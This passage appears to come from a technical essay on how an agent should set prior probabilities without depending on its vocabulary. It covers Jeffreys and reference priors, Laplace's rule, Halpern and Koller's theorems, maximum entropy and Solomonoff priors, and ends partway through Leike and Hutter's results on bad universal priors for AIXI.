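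Take a coin that lands heads with unknown probability θ. The derivative of log p is 1/θ if the coin lands heads and −1/(1 − θ) if it lands tails. The average square is θ × 1/θ² + (1 − θ) × 1/(1 − θ)², which simplifies to 1/(θ(1 − θ)). The Jeffreys prior is the square root of this, divided by π so that it adds up to 1:

w(θ) = 1/(π√(θ(1 − θ))).

The probability that θ is at most 1/4 is (2/π) × arcsin(1/2), which equals 1/3. If the agent instead describes the coin by t = √θ, the Fisher information is 4/(1 − t²) and the prior is 2/(π√(1 − t²)). Since θ ≤ 1/4 is equivalent to t ≤ 1/2, the agent computes the probability that t is at most 1/2, which is again 1/3. Uniform priors over θ and √θ gave this event probabilities of 1/4 and 1/2, respectively.

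Like any continuous prior, the Jeffreys prior is uniform over some quantity, here arcsin √θ. Jeffreys gave a reason for choosing it, which is that a toss is equally informative everywhere on that scale. *Three Lectures on Probability and Statistics* (2016) describes the idea geometrically. Fisher information defines distances between parameter values, and the Jeffreys prior spreads probability evenly over the resulting space. Coins with θ of 0.01 and 0.02 are about four times as far apart as coins with θ of 0.50 and 0.51, because tosses distinguish them more easily.

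The same lectures warn that other priors are also invariant under reparametrization. An agent could, for example, multiply the Jeffreys density by the probability that two tosses of the coin land differently. That probability doesn't depend on which parameter describes the coin, so the new rule is also invariant. It gives the claim that θ is at most 1/4 a probability of about 0.20, and the agent needs some further argument to prefer the Jeffreys prior's 1/3.

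José Bernardo introduced reference priors in 1979. A reference prior is the prior that the data are expected to change most, in the limit of many observations. Bernardo measured the change by the Kullback divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. In ordinary problems with one parameter, the result is the Jeffreys prior. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) describes a related argument about prediction. In it, the Jeffreys density makes a bound on the agent's cumulative error equal for every value of the parameter, and so makes the bound's largest value as small as possible.

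The agreement weakens when there are several parameters. Applied to μ and σ together, the Jeffreys rule gives the joint density 1/σ², a result that Jeffreys himself disliked, according to *Bayesian Analysis*. *On Bayesian Data Analysis* (2010) favours Bernardo's reference priors for this reason, and gives the example of linear regression, where an agent predicts one quantity from p others. The Jeffreys prior is then proportional to 1/σ^(p+2), where σ is now the size of the prediction errors. Each additional predictor the agent considers including therefore shifts its prior towards smaller errors, even if the predictor is irrelevant. Reference priors can avoid this, but they may depend on which parameters the agent cares about and which it regards as a nuisance.

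### A prior that depends on the experiment

The Jeffreys prior is computed from the Fisher information of an experiment, so it can change when the agent plans a different experiment. An agent that plans to toss a coin a fixed number of times gets the prior above, proportional to θ^(−1/2)(1 − θ)^(−1/2). If it plans instead to toss until it has seen r heads, it will need r/θ tosses on average, so the experiment is longer and more informative when heads are rare. The total information is then r/(θ²(1 − θ)), and the prior is proportional to θ^(−1)(1 − θ)^(−1/2). This prior gives more weight to small θ than the first and is improper.

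Two people watch the same coin land heads 3 times in 12 tosses, with the third head on the last toss. One had planned to stop after 12 tosses and the other after three heads. For both, the probability of what they saw is proportional to θ³(1 − θ)⁹, where θ is the coin's probability of heads. But if each uses the Jeffreys prior for their own stopping plan, the first gives heads a probability of about 0.27 on the next toss, and the second gives 0.24.

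This conflicts with the likelihood principle, as Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes (2025) point out in *The Bayesian Way*. Under that principle, data should affect an agent's conclusions only through the relative probabilities that the hypotheses give to what it actually observed. Some statisticians accept the conflict. *Modification of Bayesian Updating where Continuous Parameters have Differing Relationships* (2013) argues that a noninformative prior should reflect how much the data can be expected to reveal about different parameter values. It also finds that intervals from each experiment's own Jeffreys prior contain the true value about as often as they should, and that swapping the priors moves that frequency further from its target.

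The calibration result is a decent reason for a statistician to use the Jeffreys prior in a planned experiment. It is less helpful to an agent that wants to represent ignorance about a coin, since the agent learns nothing about the coin by deciding when to stop tossing it. The prior can also be difficult to use with more complicated plans. If the agent will stop as soon as it sees three heads in a row, the Jeffreys prior is again improper, as *Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians* (2017) notes. And an agent that learns from whatever happens to it may have no plan from which to calculate Fisher information.

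### Black, white and coloured

A prior that is invariant under reparametrization can still change when an agent regroups its categories. The simplest illustration uses Laplace's rule of succession. Let θ be the proportion of black objects in a large population, and let the prior on θ be uniform. After n black objects in a row, the probability that the next is black is the average of θ^(n+1) divided by the average of θ^n, which is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After s black objects out of n, it is (s + 1)/(n + 2). This rule gives the 99/100 in Huemer's example with 98 As. Laplace applied it to the sun, which he believed had risen on 1,826,213 days, and concluded that the probability that it would not rise the next day was 1 in 1,826,215.

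After 10 black objects in a row, the rule gives a probability of 11/12 that the next one is black. But the agent in the raven example that also distinguishes white from coloured objects starts with the density 2(1 − θ), so the same calculation gives it (n + 1)/(n + 3), or 11/13. The two agents' probabilities differ even though both have seen the same 10 black objects.

The rule gives the same probabilities as if the agent had seen one object of each kind before it started. Other symmetric priors in the same family replace that one imaginary object of each kind with α objects. With d categories, the probability of black after s black objects out of n is (s + α)/(n + dα). The uniform prior has α = 1, the Jeffreys prior has α = 1/2, and a prior named after the biologist J. B. S. Haldane has α = 0.

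| Prior | α | After 1 black object: two categories | Three categories | After 10 black objects: two categories | Three categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 11/12 | 11/13 |
| Jeffreys | 1/2 | 3/4 | 3/5 | 21/22 | 21/23 |
| Haldane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When an agent merges two categories, it adds their imaginary objects together. Under the uniform prior, merging white and coloured leaves one imaginary black object and two that are not black, whereas an agent that started with two categories would have one of each. The numbers agree under every grouping only if α = 0. Hutter calls the predictions with α = 0 unacceptably overconfident, because the agent becomes certain that everything is black after seeing one black object.

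Jaynes is more favourable to the Haldane prior. His 1968 paper derives it for a two-outcome experiment by imagining a population of people with conflicting information about the probability of success, θ. A new piece of evidence multiplies everyone's odds of success by the same factor. If the population is so confused that this leaves its overall distribution of opinion unchanged, that distribution must be uniform in the log odds, so its density in θ is proportional to 1/(θ(1 − θ)). This is the two-category Haldane prior, and it is improper. Transformation groups, the Jeffreys rule and plain indifference therefore give three different priors for the same coin.

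Jaynes defends the near-certainty with the example of a chemist who finds a jar of an unknown compound. When one small sample dissolves in water, the chemist concludes that all of it will. Laplace's rule gives a probability of only 2/3 that the next sample dissolves, and 2/(k + 2) that the next k samples all do, which approaches zero as k grows. Jaynes suggests that the uniform prior suits an agent that knows both results are possible, as if it had already seen one of each, and that the Haldane prior suits an agent that does not know whether both are possible.

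But the chemist's inference is reasonable because chemists have learned that samples of one compound generally behave alike. Someone who draws one black ball from an unfamiliar urn has no such knowledge, and would be rash to bet everything on the second being black. Smaller values of α make the agent's predictions depend less on how it groups the objects, but also make it more certain after a single observation. With α = 0.01, regrouping from two categories to three only changes the probability that the next object is black, after one black object, from about 0.990 to 0.981. The statistician Peter Walley responds by replacing the single prior with a set of priors, and Hutter by giving more weight to simpler hypotheses.

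An agent that already has two categories could also keep its answer of 11/12 by splitting the imaginary non-black object, assigning half to white and half to coloured. But its prior would then depend on the order in which it acquired its concepts, as with the colourful object.

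## Can any rule for setting priors ignore how the world is described?

The answers that indifference gives change under reparametrization, and those from the Jeffreys prior change under regrouping. In 2004 Halpern and Koller published theorems showing that the problem is general. If a rule gives matching answers under every equivalent description, an agent that starts from ignorance can use it to infer almost nothing beyond what logic alone implies.

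### Inference procedures and faithful redescriptions

The theorems concern what Halpern and Koller call inference procedures. An agent starts with a knowledge base, a list of constraints on probabilities such as "a bird flies with probability at least 0.9". Usually, many probability functions satisfy the constraints. An inference procedure selects some of these functions, and the agent accepts whatever is true in all the selected ones. Setting a prior from ignorance is the case where the list of constraints is empty.

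The most cautious procedure, entailment, selects every function that satisfies the constraints, so the agent believes only what follows from its information. This is safe but very weak. An agent that knows the constraint about birds can conclude nothing about red birds, because the constraint would still hold if red birds were rare and none flew.

An embedding translates the events of one description into events of another. It is faithful if one event implies another in the new description exactly when it did in the old. Mapping "colourful" to "red, blue or green" is faithful. Mapping both "it is raining" and "it is Tuesday" to the same proposition is unfaithful because it makes rain on a Wednesday impossible, so the agent would seem to have learned something just by translating.

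A procedure is representation independent if its conclusions in the two descriptions match under every faithful embedding.

### Why definite answers lead to a contradiction

Suppose a representation-independent procedure gives "colourful" a probability α, strictly between 0 and 1, when the agent knows nothing. Another agent distinguishes red, blue, green and colourless objects. One faithful embedding maps "colourful" to "red" and "colourless" to "blue, green or colourless", so red must also have probability α. Similar embeddings give α to blue and to green. But another embedding maps "colourful" to "red, blue or green", so the probability that an object is any one of the three must also be α. Since an object has only one of these colours, that probability is also 3α, which equals α only if α is 0.

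Using a range of probabilities instead of a single value does not help. If the procedure only concludes that "colourful" has a probability above 1%, an agent that distinguishes 100 shades must give each of them more than 1%, so the probabilities add up to more than 100%. An upper limit below 100% fails too, because it puts a lower limit on "colourless".

An agent whose only word is "red" has two possible states, and so does an agent whose only word is "colourful". A procedure that ignores the choice of words must therefore treat the two agents alike. The words differ in meaning, so one might object that mapping one to the other is not a redescription, but this blocks the argument only if the procedure takes meanings into account. Halpern and Koller consider these embeddings very natural, and they report that their proof techniques worked against every definition of representation independence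 they tried.

Halpern and Koller's general theorem covers all knowledge bases that only state facts, without giving probabilities. If an agent knows a fact, a representation-independent procedure gives probability 1 to whatever the fact implies and 0 to whatever it rules out. The agent can conclude at most that the probability of anything else is strictly between 0 and 1. They call such a procedure "essentially entailment". This limit also applies to population statistics, since they count as facts. An agent that knows that 90% of the birds on an island fly, and that Tweety is one of the island's birds, could not conclude that Tweety probably flies.

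The theorem does not extend to all probabilistic information. One counterexample is a procedure that concludes an event has a probability of at least 1/3 whenever the agent's information is that its probability is at least 1/4, and otherwise adds nothing. This procedure is representation independent and goes beyond what the information entails, although it is hard to imagine anyone using it. Halpern and Koller claimed a stronger theorem in 1995 but withdrew it because of a counterexample of this kind.

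They do show, for all knowledge bases, that every procedure with a stronger property, robustness, is essentially entailment. A procedure is robust if the agent's conclusions about a subject stay the same when the agent learns how that subject is connected to others, provided the new information rules out none of the probabilities that were possible before.

Suppose, for example, that an agent knows only that Ann's probability of getting a place on a course is at least 0.6, and its procedure puts the probability above 0.7. The agent then learns that Ann is one of 20 applicants for exactly 13 places, and that each applicant has a probability of at least 0.6. Ann's probability could still be anything from 0.6 to 1, so a robust procedure must still put it above 0.7. The same applies to the other 19 applicants, so the 20 probabilities would add up to more than 14, but they must add up to exactly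 13 because there are 13 places.

Robustness is easy to reject, since the number of places seems relevant to guessing Ann's chances. The assumption that unrelated matters are independent is harder to give up, but Halpern and Koller prove in their third theorem that no representation-independent procedure can make that assumption by default.

Suppose an agent knows that the probability of rain tomorrow is between 1/3 and 2/3, and knows nothing about a face-down playing card. Call it a "match" if it rains and the card is red, or if it stays dry and the card is black. If the weather and the card are independent, the probability of a match is also between 1/3 and 2/3, however probable red is. Now suppose another agent describes the card by its suit. Mapping "match" to "the card is a spade", and rain to itself, is a faithful embedding, because each of these can be true or false whether or not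 it rains. A rule that ignores how the world is described must therefore give spades a probability of at least 1/3. The same argument applies to hearts, diamonds and clubs, so the four probabilities add up to at least 4/3, when they should add up to 1.

Representation independence has a serious drawback. Halpern and Koller point out that a representation-independent procedure that conditions on new facts cannot also ignore irrelevant ones. An agent using such a procedure to estimate the chance of rain could not simply disregard the colour of a card.

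### Maximum entropy

The maximum entropy rule assumes independence by default, so it cannot be representation independent. Among the probability functions that satisfy the agent's constraints, it selects the one with the highest entropy. A function's entropy is −Σ p log p, summed over all the states, and it is higher the more evenly the function spreads probability. In base 2, two equally probable states have an entropy of 1, and four have an entropy of 2. With no constraints, the rule selects the uniform function.

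*Measure Selection* (Jaeger 2013) uses the question of life on Mars to show how maximum entropy depends on an agent's vocabulary. The agent learns that the probability of life there is at most 0.9. If its vocabulary has one proposition for life, maximum entropy gives life a probability of 1/2. If it has separate propositions for plant life and animal life, three of the four possible states include life, so the probability is 3/4. Both values are below 0.9, so the limit has no effect.

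Maximum entropy is popular despite this because it has other good properties. The mathematicians Jeff Paris and Alena Vencovská proved that it is the only rule that always gives a single answer and satisfies a list of reasonable principles. These include ignoring irrelevant information, treating unrelated matters as independent and giving the same answers when someone merely renames the states.

The centre of mass rule, which averages all the probability functions that satisfy the constraints, can give more natural answers than maximum entropy. If someone reports that a coin lands heads with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9, maximum entropy gives 0.6, the value closest to even, while centre of mass gives 0.75. Jaeger argues that 0.75 is more sensible, because the person probably saw heads on about 75% of tosses and added a margin of error. But centre of mass depends on vocabulary even more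 than maximum entropy does. If the agent also has a word for whether the coin is a quarter, but no information about whether it is one, the centre of mass answer falls to about 0.73, while maximum entropy still gives 0.6.

### Allowing only some redescriptions

Halpern and Koller propose a compromise called selective invariance. A procedure should give matching answers under a chosen class of reasonable redescriptions, but may give different answers under others. For example, it might have to give matching answers when "colourful" is divided into red, blue and green, but not when "red" is replaced with "sparrow".

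To build such a procedure, they start with a prior for each description and update it using relative entropy, another name for the Kullback divergence. For a new probability function q and an old one p, it is

KL(q‖p) = Σ q log(q/p).

When the agent learns a constraint, it adopts the probability function closest to its prior among those that satisfy the constraint. If the constraint is a plain fact, this is the same as conditioning on that fact.

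Suppose one agent assigns probability 1/4 each to red, blue, green and colourless, and another, with a coarser vocabulary, assigns 3/4 to colourful and 1/4 to colourless. Both then learn that the probability of "colourful" is 0.6. The first agent moves to 0.2 for each colour and 0.4 for colourless, and the second moves to 0.6 and 0.4, so they still agree. In general, two priors that match before such an update also match after it, because the update leaves the ratios within each coarse category unchanged.

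Halpern and Koller conclude that such a procedure gives the same answers after a redescription if and only if its priors for the two descriptions match. Its dependence on representation therefore comes entirely from the priors. Maximum entropy is the version that starts from a uniform prior, so its answers change when a redescription splits some possibilities more finely than others.

The procedure can also start with a set of priors for each description. Requiring invariance under every faithful embedding would force that set to include every prior that gives no contingent event a probability of 0 or 1, and the agent could then conclude little beyond what its evidence entails. If invariance is required under fewer redescriptions, the set can be smaller and the agent can conclude more.

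Halpern and Koller show how to keep independence as a default. Suppose the vocabulary has one group of words for colours and another for birds, and the agent starts with the set of all priors that make the two groups independent. It learns that an object has a probability of at least 0.6 of being colourful and at least 0.5 of being a sparrow. It concludes that the probability of a colourful sparrow is at least 0.3, whereas entailment alone would give only 0.1. Dividing "colourful" into three colours, or "sparrow" into house sparrows and tree sparrows, does not affect this answer. But redescriptions that move words from one group to the other can change the agent's conclusions.

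The compromise works well if a designer knows which redescriptions are reasonable, but it is less useful to an agent that develops its own concepts. If the agent starts sorting birds by a type of plumage that depends on both species and colour, it has to decide whether the default assumption of independence still applies. Jaynes's transformation groups have the same weakness, since someone has to choose which symmetries to impose.

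Titelbaum (2010), in *Not Enough There There*, gives a strong argument that an agent cannot learn from experience which concepts to favour. After seeing a thousand green emeralds, most people think the evidence favours the next one being green. But those emeralds were also all "grue", the philosopher Nelson Goodman's word for things that are green if observed up to now and blue otherwise. An agent that generalised from "grue" instead of "green" would expect the next emerald to be blue.

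Titelbaum generalizes the problem to any evidence and any two hypotheses with no relations of logical implication among them. One can always construct a language in which swapping some of the predicates turns each hypothesis into the other and leaves the content of the evidence unchanged. Evidence can therefore favour one of the hypotheses only if something privileges certain properties, or a certain language, before the evidence arrives. The agent cannot learn from the same evidence which properties are privileged, because it would already need to know that to interpret the evidence.

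Titelbaum also considers an agent that starts with a guess about the privileged properties and adjusts the guess and its conclusions until they fit together. The result either depends on the initial guess or is the same for every guess, in which case the method of adjustment must already treat "green" and "grue" differently. The agent also cannot just trust its most established words, since chemists in the late eighteenth century had used "phlogiston" for longer than "oxygen".

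Titelbaum's argument is about a fixed body of evidence, and he accepts that an agent that keeps gathering evidence may gradually correct a bad start. But this doesn't help the agent choose its first prior, because it must do so before it has that further evidence.

### Answering only what the information mentions

Jaeger instead turns almost any selection rule into a representation-independent one. The agent first finds the coarsest partition in which it can still state its constraints, then applies the rule only to that partition and has no opinion about finer distinctions. An agent that knows only that the probability of life on Mars is at most 0.9 uses two cells, life and no life, even if it has separate words for plants and animals. The table gives the resulting probability of life when the underlying rule is maximum entropy.

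| What the agent knows | Maximum entropy, one word for life | Maximum entropy, separate words for plants and animals | Jaeger's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/2 | 3/4 | Anything from 0 to 1 |
| Life has a probability of at most 0.9 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| The same, and plant life has a probability of at most 0.6 | The agent cannot express this | 3/4 | 2/3 |

Jaeger's version is compatible with Halpern and Koller's theorem about facts because its definite answers come from probabilistic information, and an agent with no information gets no answer. But even trivial information can have a large effect. For example, learning that the probability of life is at most 0.999 takes the agent from having no opinion to assigning life a probability of exactly 1/2. Jaeger defends this jump by arguing that mentioning life introduces it as a concept the agent has to take into account.

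The last row of the table is harder to defend. An agent that gives life a probability of 1/2 already accepts that the probability of plant life is at most 1/2, and so below 0.6. Yet when it learns that the probability of plant life is at most 0.6, it raises its probability of life to 2/3. Its conclusions no longer depend on its vocabulary, but they depend too much on which concepts its information mentions.

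Grünwald (2013), in *Maximum Entropy and the Glasses You are Looking Through*, questions whether the agent should treat the maximum entropy function as a belief. He shows that it is the best cautious strategy in a betting game where a gambler divides his capital among tickets for the possible outcomes and reinvests his winnings each round. The gambler knows only that the true probabilities satisfy some constraints, and wants his capital to grow as fast as possible in the worst case.

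Grünwald imagines a Mr. X, who distinguishes outcomes 1, 2 and 3, and a Mrs. Y, who cannot tell 2 from 3. Maximum entropy gives outcome 1 a probability of 1/3 for Mr. X and 1/2 for Mrs. Y. Both make sense as betting strategies. If each of Mr. X's three tickets pays three times its price, he is sure to keep his capital by putting a third of it on each. Mrs. Y can do the same by putting half on each of her two tickets, if each pays twice its price. But if her ticket for outcome 1 pays three times its price and her ticket for "2 or 3" pays one and a half times, her safe strategy is to put a third on outcome 1, as Mr. X does.

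Grünwald proves that once the payouts are fixed (formally, once there is a measure over the possibilities), maximum entropy gives the same answers in every description that can express the constraints. The disagreement between descriptions therefore comes from the choice of measure, but an agent that starts from ignorance has no measure and needs the rule to provide one.

Where no measure is available, Grünwald suggests being indifferent over the values of the quantity the agent has information about. Suppose the agent knows the average number of children per household in a town. It can then estimate the share of households with no children, and the answer does not depend on whether its vocabulary also includes cars or incomes. The agent should not use the rule to estimate how many households own a car, because the number of children does not determine that. Like Jaeger's method, the rule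 gives sensible answers to some questions, but it gives no answers if the agent has no information.

### Agents that already have a prior

Halpern and Koller's theorems limit the rules that produce priors, but not an agent that already has a prior and conditions it on evidence. Such an agent updates in the same way however the evidence is described. If red, blue and green are the only colours, learning that an object is colourless changes the agent's beliefs exactly as learning that the object is not red, blue or green does. Subjective Bayesians can therefore accept all the theorems.

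The Jeffreys prior is also outside their scope because it uses the probabilities of the data under each hypothesis, as well as a set of possibilities and constraints on those possibilities.

An agent that has a prior can still run into the problem when it learns a finer distinction, because it must divide the old cell's probability among the new cells. If it uses a rule that depends only on the new description, Halpern and Koller's argument applies again inside the old cell. Williamson (2003), in *Bayesianism and Language Change*, describes the common objection to Bayesian accounts of science that Bayesianism can only handle a fixed language, while the language of science regularly changes. He argues that Bayesians can answer this objection with formal tools for modelling changes of language.

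### Does a vocabulary carry information?

One can also accept the theorems and conclude that priors should depend on vocabulary, as Paris and Vencovská do. They argue that whether someone speaks of life on Mars or of plant life and animal life there is relevant information that may reasonably affect an agent's conclusions. Halpern and Koller have some sympathy for this view and regard the choice of language as a way to encode a designer's bias. But their sensor puzzle, in which two agents disagree about the distance to a tree before observing anything, counts against the view.

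Paris and Vencovská are right about some vocabularies. If an engineer who knows the area gives a robot a sensor with a range of 10 metres, the robot has some reason to expect nearby objects. But the robot can condition on how it was designed, and that evidence doesn't change if someone later swaps the sensors. If the engineer had assigned the sensors by tossing a coin, the assignment would not be evidence about the tree, and the two agents would have no reason to disagree. In neither case should the vocabulary itself affect the agent's beliefs.

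This reply assumes that the agent can already assign probabilities to what its designers knew, so the agent needs a prior over those possibilities too. An agent cannot avoid some bias, and Halpern and Koller's theorems rule out removing it by treating all descriptions alike. But the sensor puzzle is a good reason not to let that bias depend on whichever vocabulary the agent happens to have.

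## Does favouring simpler hypotheses remove the dependence?

If an agent needs some bias, a preference for simple hypotheses is an obvious candidate, and scientists already have one. In the 1960s the mathematician Ray Solomonoff turned this preference into a prior by measuring simplicity as the length of a computer program. Solomonoff's prior stays at least approximately the same under many redescriptions that change the probabilities assigned by the principle of indifference. But the length of a program depends on the programming language, so this measure of simplicity is not a property of the hypothesis alone. For an agent that chooses its own actions, a bad choice of language can do permanent damage.

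### Measuring simplicity

A Turing machine is an idealized computer with unlimited memory. It is universal if it can imitate any other Turing machine by reading a suitable string of bits, called an interpreter, before that machine's program. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a chosen universal machine output x. A string of a million ones has low complexity because a short program with a loop can print it. A typical record of a million coin tosses has a complexity of about a million bits because no program much shorter than the record can print it.

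A hypothesis also has a complexity, since one can write it as a program that computes the probability of every possible observation. A hypothesis with a complexity of K bits gets a prior weight of 2^(−K), so each additional bit halves the weight. Each program must mark where it ends, so that no program is the beginning of another. This keeps the sum of all the weights at or below 1.

Solomonoff's own version feeds the machine random bits as its program. The prior probability of a string x is the chance that the output begins with x:

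M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)),

where ℓ(p) is the length of program p, and the sum runs over the programs whose output begins with x, leaving out those that only add unused bits to a shorter one. The two versions agree up to a constant factor, and both go by the name of the Solomonoff prior.

The prior is attractive for an agent whose concepts change because it already covers every hypothesis that a computer can work with, so an ideal agent with unlimited computing power would never need to add one. Hutter argues that the weight of a theory such as general relativity does not depend on whether anyone has thought of it, or on whether astronomers already know the facts about Mercury's orbit that it explains. A theory built around known facts has to contain them, which makes it longer and lowers its weight.

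### Indifference over codes

Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, derive the prior from the principle of indifference, which makes the assumptions behind the prior easy to see. In their example, an unopened box contains an apple, an orange or a carrot. One code uses binary digits. The first digit is 0 for the carrot, the only vegetable, and 1 for a fruit, and a second digit then separates apples from oranges. An agent that is indifferent at each digit gives the carrot 1/2 and each fruit 1/4. Another code has one letter for each object, and indifference over the letters gives each object 1/3. The probabilities therefore depend on the choice of code, just as they depended on the choice of list of states in the colourful object example.

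An object with a binary code of length ℓ gets probability 2^(−ℓ), and an object with several codes gets the sum of their probabilities. If the codes are the programs of a universal Turing machine, this rule yields the Solomonoff prior. The prior therefore applies an indifference principle to the bits of a program, treating 0 and 1 as equally likely, and choosing a machine means choosing, in Sunehag and Hutter's words, "which distinctions we will apply our indifference principle to".

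A universal machine does have an advantage over an ordinary code. It can run any other computable code through an interpreter. If the interpreter is i bits long, the machine gives every object at least 2^(−i) times the probability that the other code gives it, so an object the other code favours never gets zero probability. The guarantee is weak, though. With a 20-bit interpreter, the carrot, which has probability 1/2 under the binary code, is guaranteed a probability of only about one in two million on the universal machine.

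### Invariance up to a constant

Hutter applies the prior to an urn with an unknown proportion θ of black balls. Each value of θ that a program can compute gets a weight of 2^(−K(θ)), and all other values get zero. Since the weights belong to individual values, there is no density for a change of variable to stretch. Suppose the agent describes the urn by t = √θ instead. The hypothesis that exactly a quarter of the balls are black is θ = 1/4 in one description and t = 1/2 in the other. Adding an instruction to square the result turns any program for t into a program for θ, so

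K(θ) ≤ K(t) + c,

where c is the length of that instruction. An instruction to take the square root gives a similar inequality in the other direction. If neither instruction is longer than c, the weights that the rule assigns in the two descriptions differ by a factor of at most 2^c, and the same c covers every value of θ.

Regrouping hypotheses is harder to handle. When an agent starts to distinguish white ravens from coloured ones, the hypothesis that a proportion θ of ravens are black splits into infinitely many finer hypotheses about how the rest divide. The agent recovers the original hypothesis's weight by adding up the weights of the finer ones. Under indifference, this sum favours small values of θ. Hutter proves that under the Solomonoff prior it equals 2^(−K(θ)) up to a constant factor. The sum cannot be much smaller because one finer hypothesis, that all the other ravens are white,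 needs a program only slightly longer than the one for θ. It cannot be much larger because the sums form a prior over θ that a program can approximate from below, and 2^(−K) gives every hypothesis at least a fixed fraction of the weight that any such prior gives it. Most of the finer hypotheses need such long programs that even infinitely many of them add little.

The Solomonoff prior also works better than a uniform prior for general laws. Under a uniform density over θ, someone who has seen 100 ravens from a population of 10,000, and found all 100 black, gives a probability of only about 1% to all 10,000 being black. The Solomonoff prior gives θ = 1 a substantial weight of its own, because 1 is a simple number. Hutter illustrates the effect by putting half the prior on θ = 1 and spreading the other half evenly. One black raven then raises the probability that all ravens are black to 2/3,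 and 100 raise it to 101/102.

Halpern and Koller's theorem is compatible with all this because it concerns exact agreement. Agreement up to a constant factor is much weaker, and with finitely many possibilities it requires almost nothing. The probabilities of 1/2, 3/4 and 7/8 for "colourful" differ by less than a factor of two. Halpern and Koller derive a contradiction because α would have to equal 3α, but those differ only by a factor of three. Hutter's result is informative only when an agent considers infinitely many hypotheses, because a single factor then has to cover them all.

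It also applies only to simple changes of description. Squaring a number takes a short program, but an agent that learns its concepts from data may have no short translation between its old categories and its new ones. If the shortest translation takes 1,000 bits, the weights can differ by a factor of 2^1000, or about 10^301.

### How much the machine can matter

Changing the machine has the same kind of effect. If programs for machine A need a 100-bit interpreter to run on machine B, complexities on B are at most 100 bits higher than on A. A hundred bits is only about a dozen typed characters, but a hypothesis's weight could fall by a factor of up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. One hypothesis can lose weight while another gains it, so the change in their odds depends on the interpreters in both directions. The odds can change by a factor of up to 2ⁿ, where n is the combined length of the two interpreters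 in bits, so the limit is 2²⁰⁰ if each takes 100 bits.

Suppose that on one machine "all emeralds are green" takes 30 bits and "all emeralds are grue" takes 60. The prior odds are 2^30 to one, or about a billion to one, in favour of green. A second machine could give odds of 2^70 to one in favour of grue if the interpreters that let each machine run the other's programs total 100 bits. Every emerald seen so far fits both hypotheses, so the evidence doesn't change either machine's odds.

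In an ordinary programming language, a program that prints zeros for ever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then ones. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, points out that the second program is shorter on a "gruesome" machine with different basic operations. An agent that favours shorter programs on such a machine may expect a one after seeing ten zeros.

Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, shows how easy it is to build a universal machine with a bad prior. If we toss a coin a million times and record the results as a string s, then s almost certainly has a prior probability of around 2^(−1,000,000) on an ordinary machine. But we can design another machine that outputs s if the first bit of its program is 0, and otherwise runs the remaining bits as the ordinary machine would. This machine is also universal, yet it gives s a probability of more than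 1/2.

Hutter accepts that predictions for sequences shorter than a typical interpreter "can be arbitrary". He proposes giving the agent all available scientific knowledge before it predicts anything, because predictions from different reasonable machines differ less when the sequence is long. This is good advice for a scientist, but an agent that starts without that knowledge cannot follow it.

An agent's predictions also depend on how someone encodes its observations as bits, which Neth mentions and sets aside. Suppose a simple program predicts that a run of ones will continue. If 1 stands for a green emerald, the program predicts that the next emerald will be green, but if 1 stands for a grue emerald, it predicts that the next one will be blue. The agent's ontology can therefore affect its predictions through the encoding of its sensor data, even after its designer has chosen a machine.

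### When evidence washes out the choice

A bad choice of machine does limited harm to an agent that only predicts. Suppose a program of K bits generates the sequence the agent observes. The agent's prior gives the whole sequence a probability of at least 2^(−K). Each time the agent gives the actual next bit a probability of 1/2 or less, the probability it has given to the sequence so far falls by at least half. This can happen at most K times, because otherwise that probability would drop below 2^(−K). If the program is 100 bits longer on another machine, the limit there is K + 100. Hutter gives comparable bounds for random processes, where the agent's probabilities approach the true ones.

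These bounds limit the number of mistakes but not their timing. After n ones in a row, the probability that the Solomonoff prior gives to a zero is roughly 2^(−K(n)), so it jumps whenever n has a short description. An agent that has seen the sun rise every morning gives a higher probability to it failing to rise on day 2^20 than on a typical day near it. Hutter finds this odd but not absurd, since people had reason to expect software failures on 1 January 2000.

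Any two Solomonoff priors will also almost certainly come to agree about all future observations as they learn from the same data. Neth derives this from a standard theorem of Bayesian statistics, which applies because each prior gives every finite sequence at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the other gives it, so they agree on which events have probability zero. This is little help with a decision that the agent has to make now, because however many green emeralds it has seen, there is some universal machine on which it would expect the next one to be blue.

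Evidence cannot change the odds between hypotheses that make the same predictions, because conditioning scales their weights by the same factor. An agent that cares which concepts are right, as well as what it will see, may therefore never lose the bias introduced by its choice of machine.

Evidence can also be very slow to separate hypotheses that make nearly the same predictions. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (Troiani and Murfet, 2026) relates the number of bits needed to describe a statistical model, which is fixed however much data arrives, to the penalty for its adjustable parameters, which grows with the number of observations n. In ordinary cases the penalty is half of log₂ n bits per parameter, so an unnecessary parameter adds about 10 bits after a million observations and 15 after a billion. If a change of machine gives the model with the unnecessary parameter a 100-bit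 advantage, the agent needs about 2^200 observations to overcome it. This matters little for forecasting, because the extra parameter soon settles at a value where it makes almost no difference, but an agent that wants to know which quantities exist would keep believing in one that doesn't.

### Agents that choose what they observe

A forecaster sees the next observation whatever it predicted, but an agent that acts may never see the observations that would correct its prior. Hutter's AIXI is an ideal agent with a Solomonoff prior over all computable environments, which take its actions as input and return observations and rewards. It always chooses the action with the highest expected future reward. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that AIXI has no counterpart to the forecaster's guarantee, because the priors defined by some universal machines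 make it behave very badly.

On one such machine, AIXI has no reason to prefer any action. Suppose the agent acts for m steps and chooses 0 or 1 at each. The machine uses the first m bits of every program to scramble these choices. A 1 reverses the action at that step, and a 0 leaves it unchanged. The bits are random, so the scrambled action is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the agent does, and every policy has the same expected reward. Leike and Hutter call the resulting prior the indifference prior. They regard the machine as unnatural, since all of its programs are longer than m bits and the construction fails if the agent acts for more than m steps.

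Their dogmatic prior is more troubling. It can be built around any computable policy, such as always pulling the left lever on a two-lever machine. It includes an environment with rewards from 0 to 1 that behaves as an ordinary Solomonoff prior would predict while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever once the agent deviates. The dogmatic prior assigns a weight of 1/2 to this environment and ε/2 to the ordinary prior, where ε is a small number.

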